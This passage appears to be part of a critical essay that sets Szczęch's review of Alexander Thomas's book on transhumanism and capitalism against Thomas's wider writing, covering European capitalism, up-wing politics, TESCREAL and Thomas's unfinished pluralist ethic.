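The Polish review is more critical. Szczęch (2025), in *Alexander Thomas, The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, thinks Thomas characterizes both transhumanism and capitalism too broadly. But he agrees that advanced capitalism cannot deliver the values transhumanists profess, and he recommends the book to them as a sobering read. He also wrote to Thomas, who confirmed that he does not identify with Marxism.

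One of his examples is Euro-Transhumanism, a current rooted in continental European philosophy that he dates to about 2022. Szczęch says that it leaves individuals more freedom to decide about themselves, so some of Thomas's charges do not apply to it. In *Euro-Transhumanism*, the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner instead presents it as an alternative to the "individualistic, technocratic focus" of classic transhumanism. The two therefore disagree about which version is individualistic, but they agree that the movement is split. Sorgner (2026) associates the classic version with Silicon Valley in *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*.

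Thomas has only a partial answer. He calls transhumanism a "broad church" and warns that many of its members may reject particular thinkers. This protects him from the charge that he treats all transhumanists as alike, but it does not show that his criticisms apply to the European current. Szczęch allows that this current may have been too new for the book. But Thomas knew some of Sorgner's work, and cites him for the idea that ethics is "fictive", meaning that people make it up.

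Szczęch also argues that the critique fits American capitalism much better than European capitalism. Big American technology firms are worth trillions of dollars and must keep raising their profits, whereas the European Union restrains competition with many regulations. Thomas acknowledges on page 37 that countries practise different forms of capitalism, but he uses one term for all of them because he thinks neoliberal ideas have done much to shape the whole system.

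Thomas could add that these national forms compete, so a country that restrains its firms may lose business to one that does not. That is a reason to expect pressure on European rules, but it does not show that they fail. He would need to compare countries to find out how much regulation can achieve.

A related objection is that corporate power is great but, at least for now, not total. Szczęch points to open-source and open-science projects, which also produce AI tools, and to the EU's regulation of AI and social media platforms. The book has a better reply to this objection. Thomas argues on page 217 that the attempt at total control behind Data Totalitarianism is "futile", because its technologies create new complexity that nobody can manage. He and Szczęch agree that control is incomplete, but for different reasons. Szczęch's examples are more encouraging because they involve people deliberately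 building alternatives.

### The benefits of competition

Szczęch finds Thomas's account of competition too negative, because competition has also driven the development that gave people longer and better lives. Thomas could accept this point, since he grants that science makes genuine progress and follows the philosopher Amy Allen in holding that progress in one area can occur alongside regress in another. But he does not weigh the gains against the harm. This omission matters because, as Szczęch notes, critical posthumanists are willing to slow development to prevent its bad effects. If that delayed new medicines, a compassionate person would have to take into account the patients who died waiting for them.

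### From ideas to practice

Szczęch also challenges the central thesis, arguing that transhumanists and capitalists need not act alike even if they share ideas. Thomas himself finds contradictions between transhumanist values and capitalist practice. The book contains little that answers this objection, since it mostly points to similarities between transhumanism and capitalism.

His 2025 article on "up" and "down" politics comes closer to an answer. Thomas takes the terms from the futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who in 1973 called for "up-wingers" who would accept no human limit as permanent. Thomas now argues that up-wing ideas support authoritarian politics because they rank people by intelligence, encourage the rich to escape into private enclaves, bunkers or space, and make present injustice look small compared with the size of the future.

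The article also traces some actual connections. Peter Thiel, who had a role in transhumanist organisations, is a benefactor of Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to break up democratic states into privately owned autocracies run by chief executives or monarchs. This shows that the same rich man supported both causes, but not that one led to the other. Elsewhere the evidence is thin. Thomas writes that Yarvin's plan to retire all government employees "seemingly inspired" Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and quotes an anonymous memorandum about Musk's takeover of federal infrastructure.

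Some of Thomas's own material supports Szczęch. Thomas describes longtermism and effective accelerationism as offshoots or relatives of transhumanism. Longtermists worry that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, while effective accelerationists want to develop it as fast as possible without regulation. Both groups have high hopes for intelligence and technology but disagree about what governments should do.

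Thomas has continued to make the political case in interviews. On The Good Robot's *Transhumanist Fantasies with Alexander Thomas*, he criticised transhumanists for reducing life to information processing. In January 2026, he told Dystopia Now how the Extropians' libertarian fantasies connect to today's right-wing authoritarianism.

No prominent transhumanist appears to have answered the book directly. The closest thing to a reply is Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), in which James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected to the acronym "TESCREAL" and discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use the acronym to group transhumanism with Extropianism, longtermism and several other movements. If Hughes and Sennesh can offer a credible left-wing futurism, Thomas will have to explain why people could not pursue enhancement without capitalism.

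### An unfinished ethic

Szczęch is least satisfied with the alternative Thomas proposes. He complains that Thomas treats pluralism as valuable without saying whether he means a plurality of opinions, values, attitudes or something else. The context suggests that Thomas mainly means values and points of view, since he attacks the idea of a single worldview that settles every moral question. The missing definition still matters, because people can welcome many opinions while enforcing a single set of laws.

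A vague pluralism becomes a practical problem once everyone's interests count, including those of other species. Szczęch thinks decision-makers would either be paralysed or need an arbiter with superhuman judgment, perhaps a god or an AI. In the second case, critical posthumanists would end up wanting the superior moral intellect that transhumanists hope to build. Thomas plainly rejects any such arbiter, so paralysis is the more serious threat to his view. Adorno's rule would let people exclude the worst options, but they would still need a way to choose among the rest, such as a vote. Thomas does not develop one.

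Szczęch's overall complaint is that the new ethic is only a few general statements. He also wanted more concrete cases, and suggests Samsung's political influence in South Korea as an example of how corporate and technical power combine. Thomas promised only to "sketch an outline", so he can hardly dispute the description. In his 2025 article, Thomas defends vagueness by quoting Loh's argument that a detailed ethical theory tends to become an inflexible division between right and wrong. That may be a good reason to keep a theory open, but an official who has to approve or refuse a new drug still needs an answer. Thomas partly concedes this, writing that critical posthumanists do not always prescribe as well as they describe.
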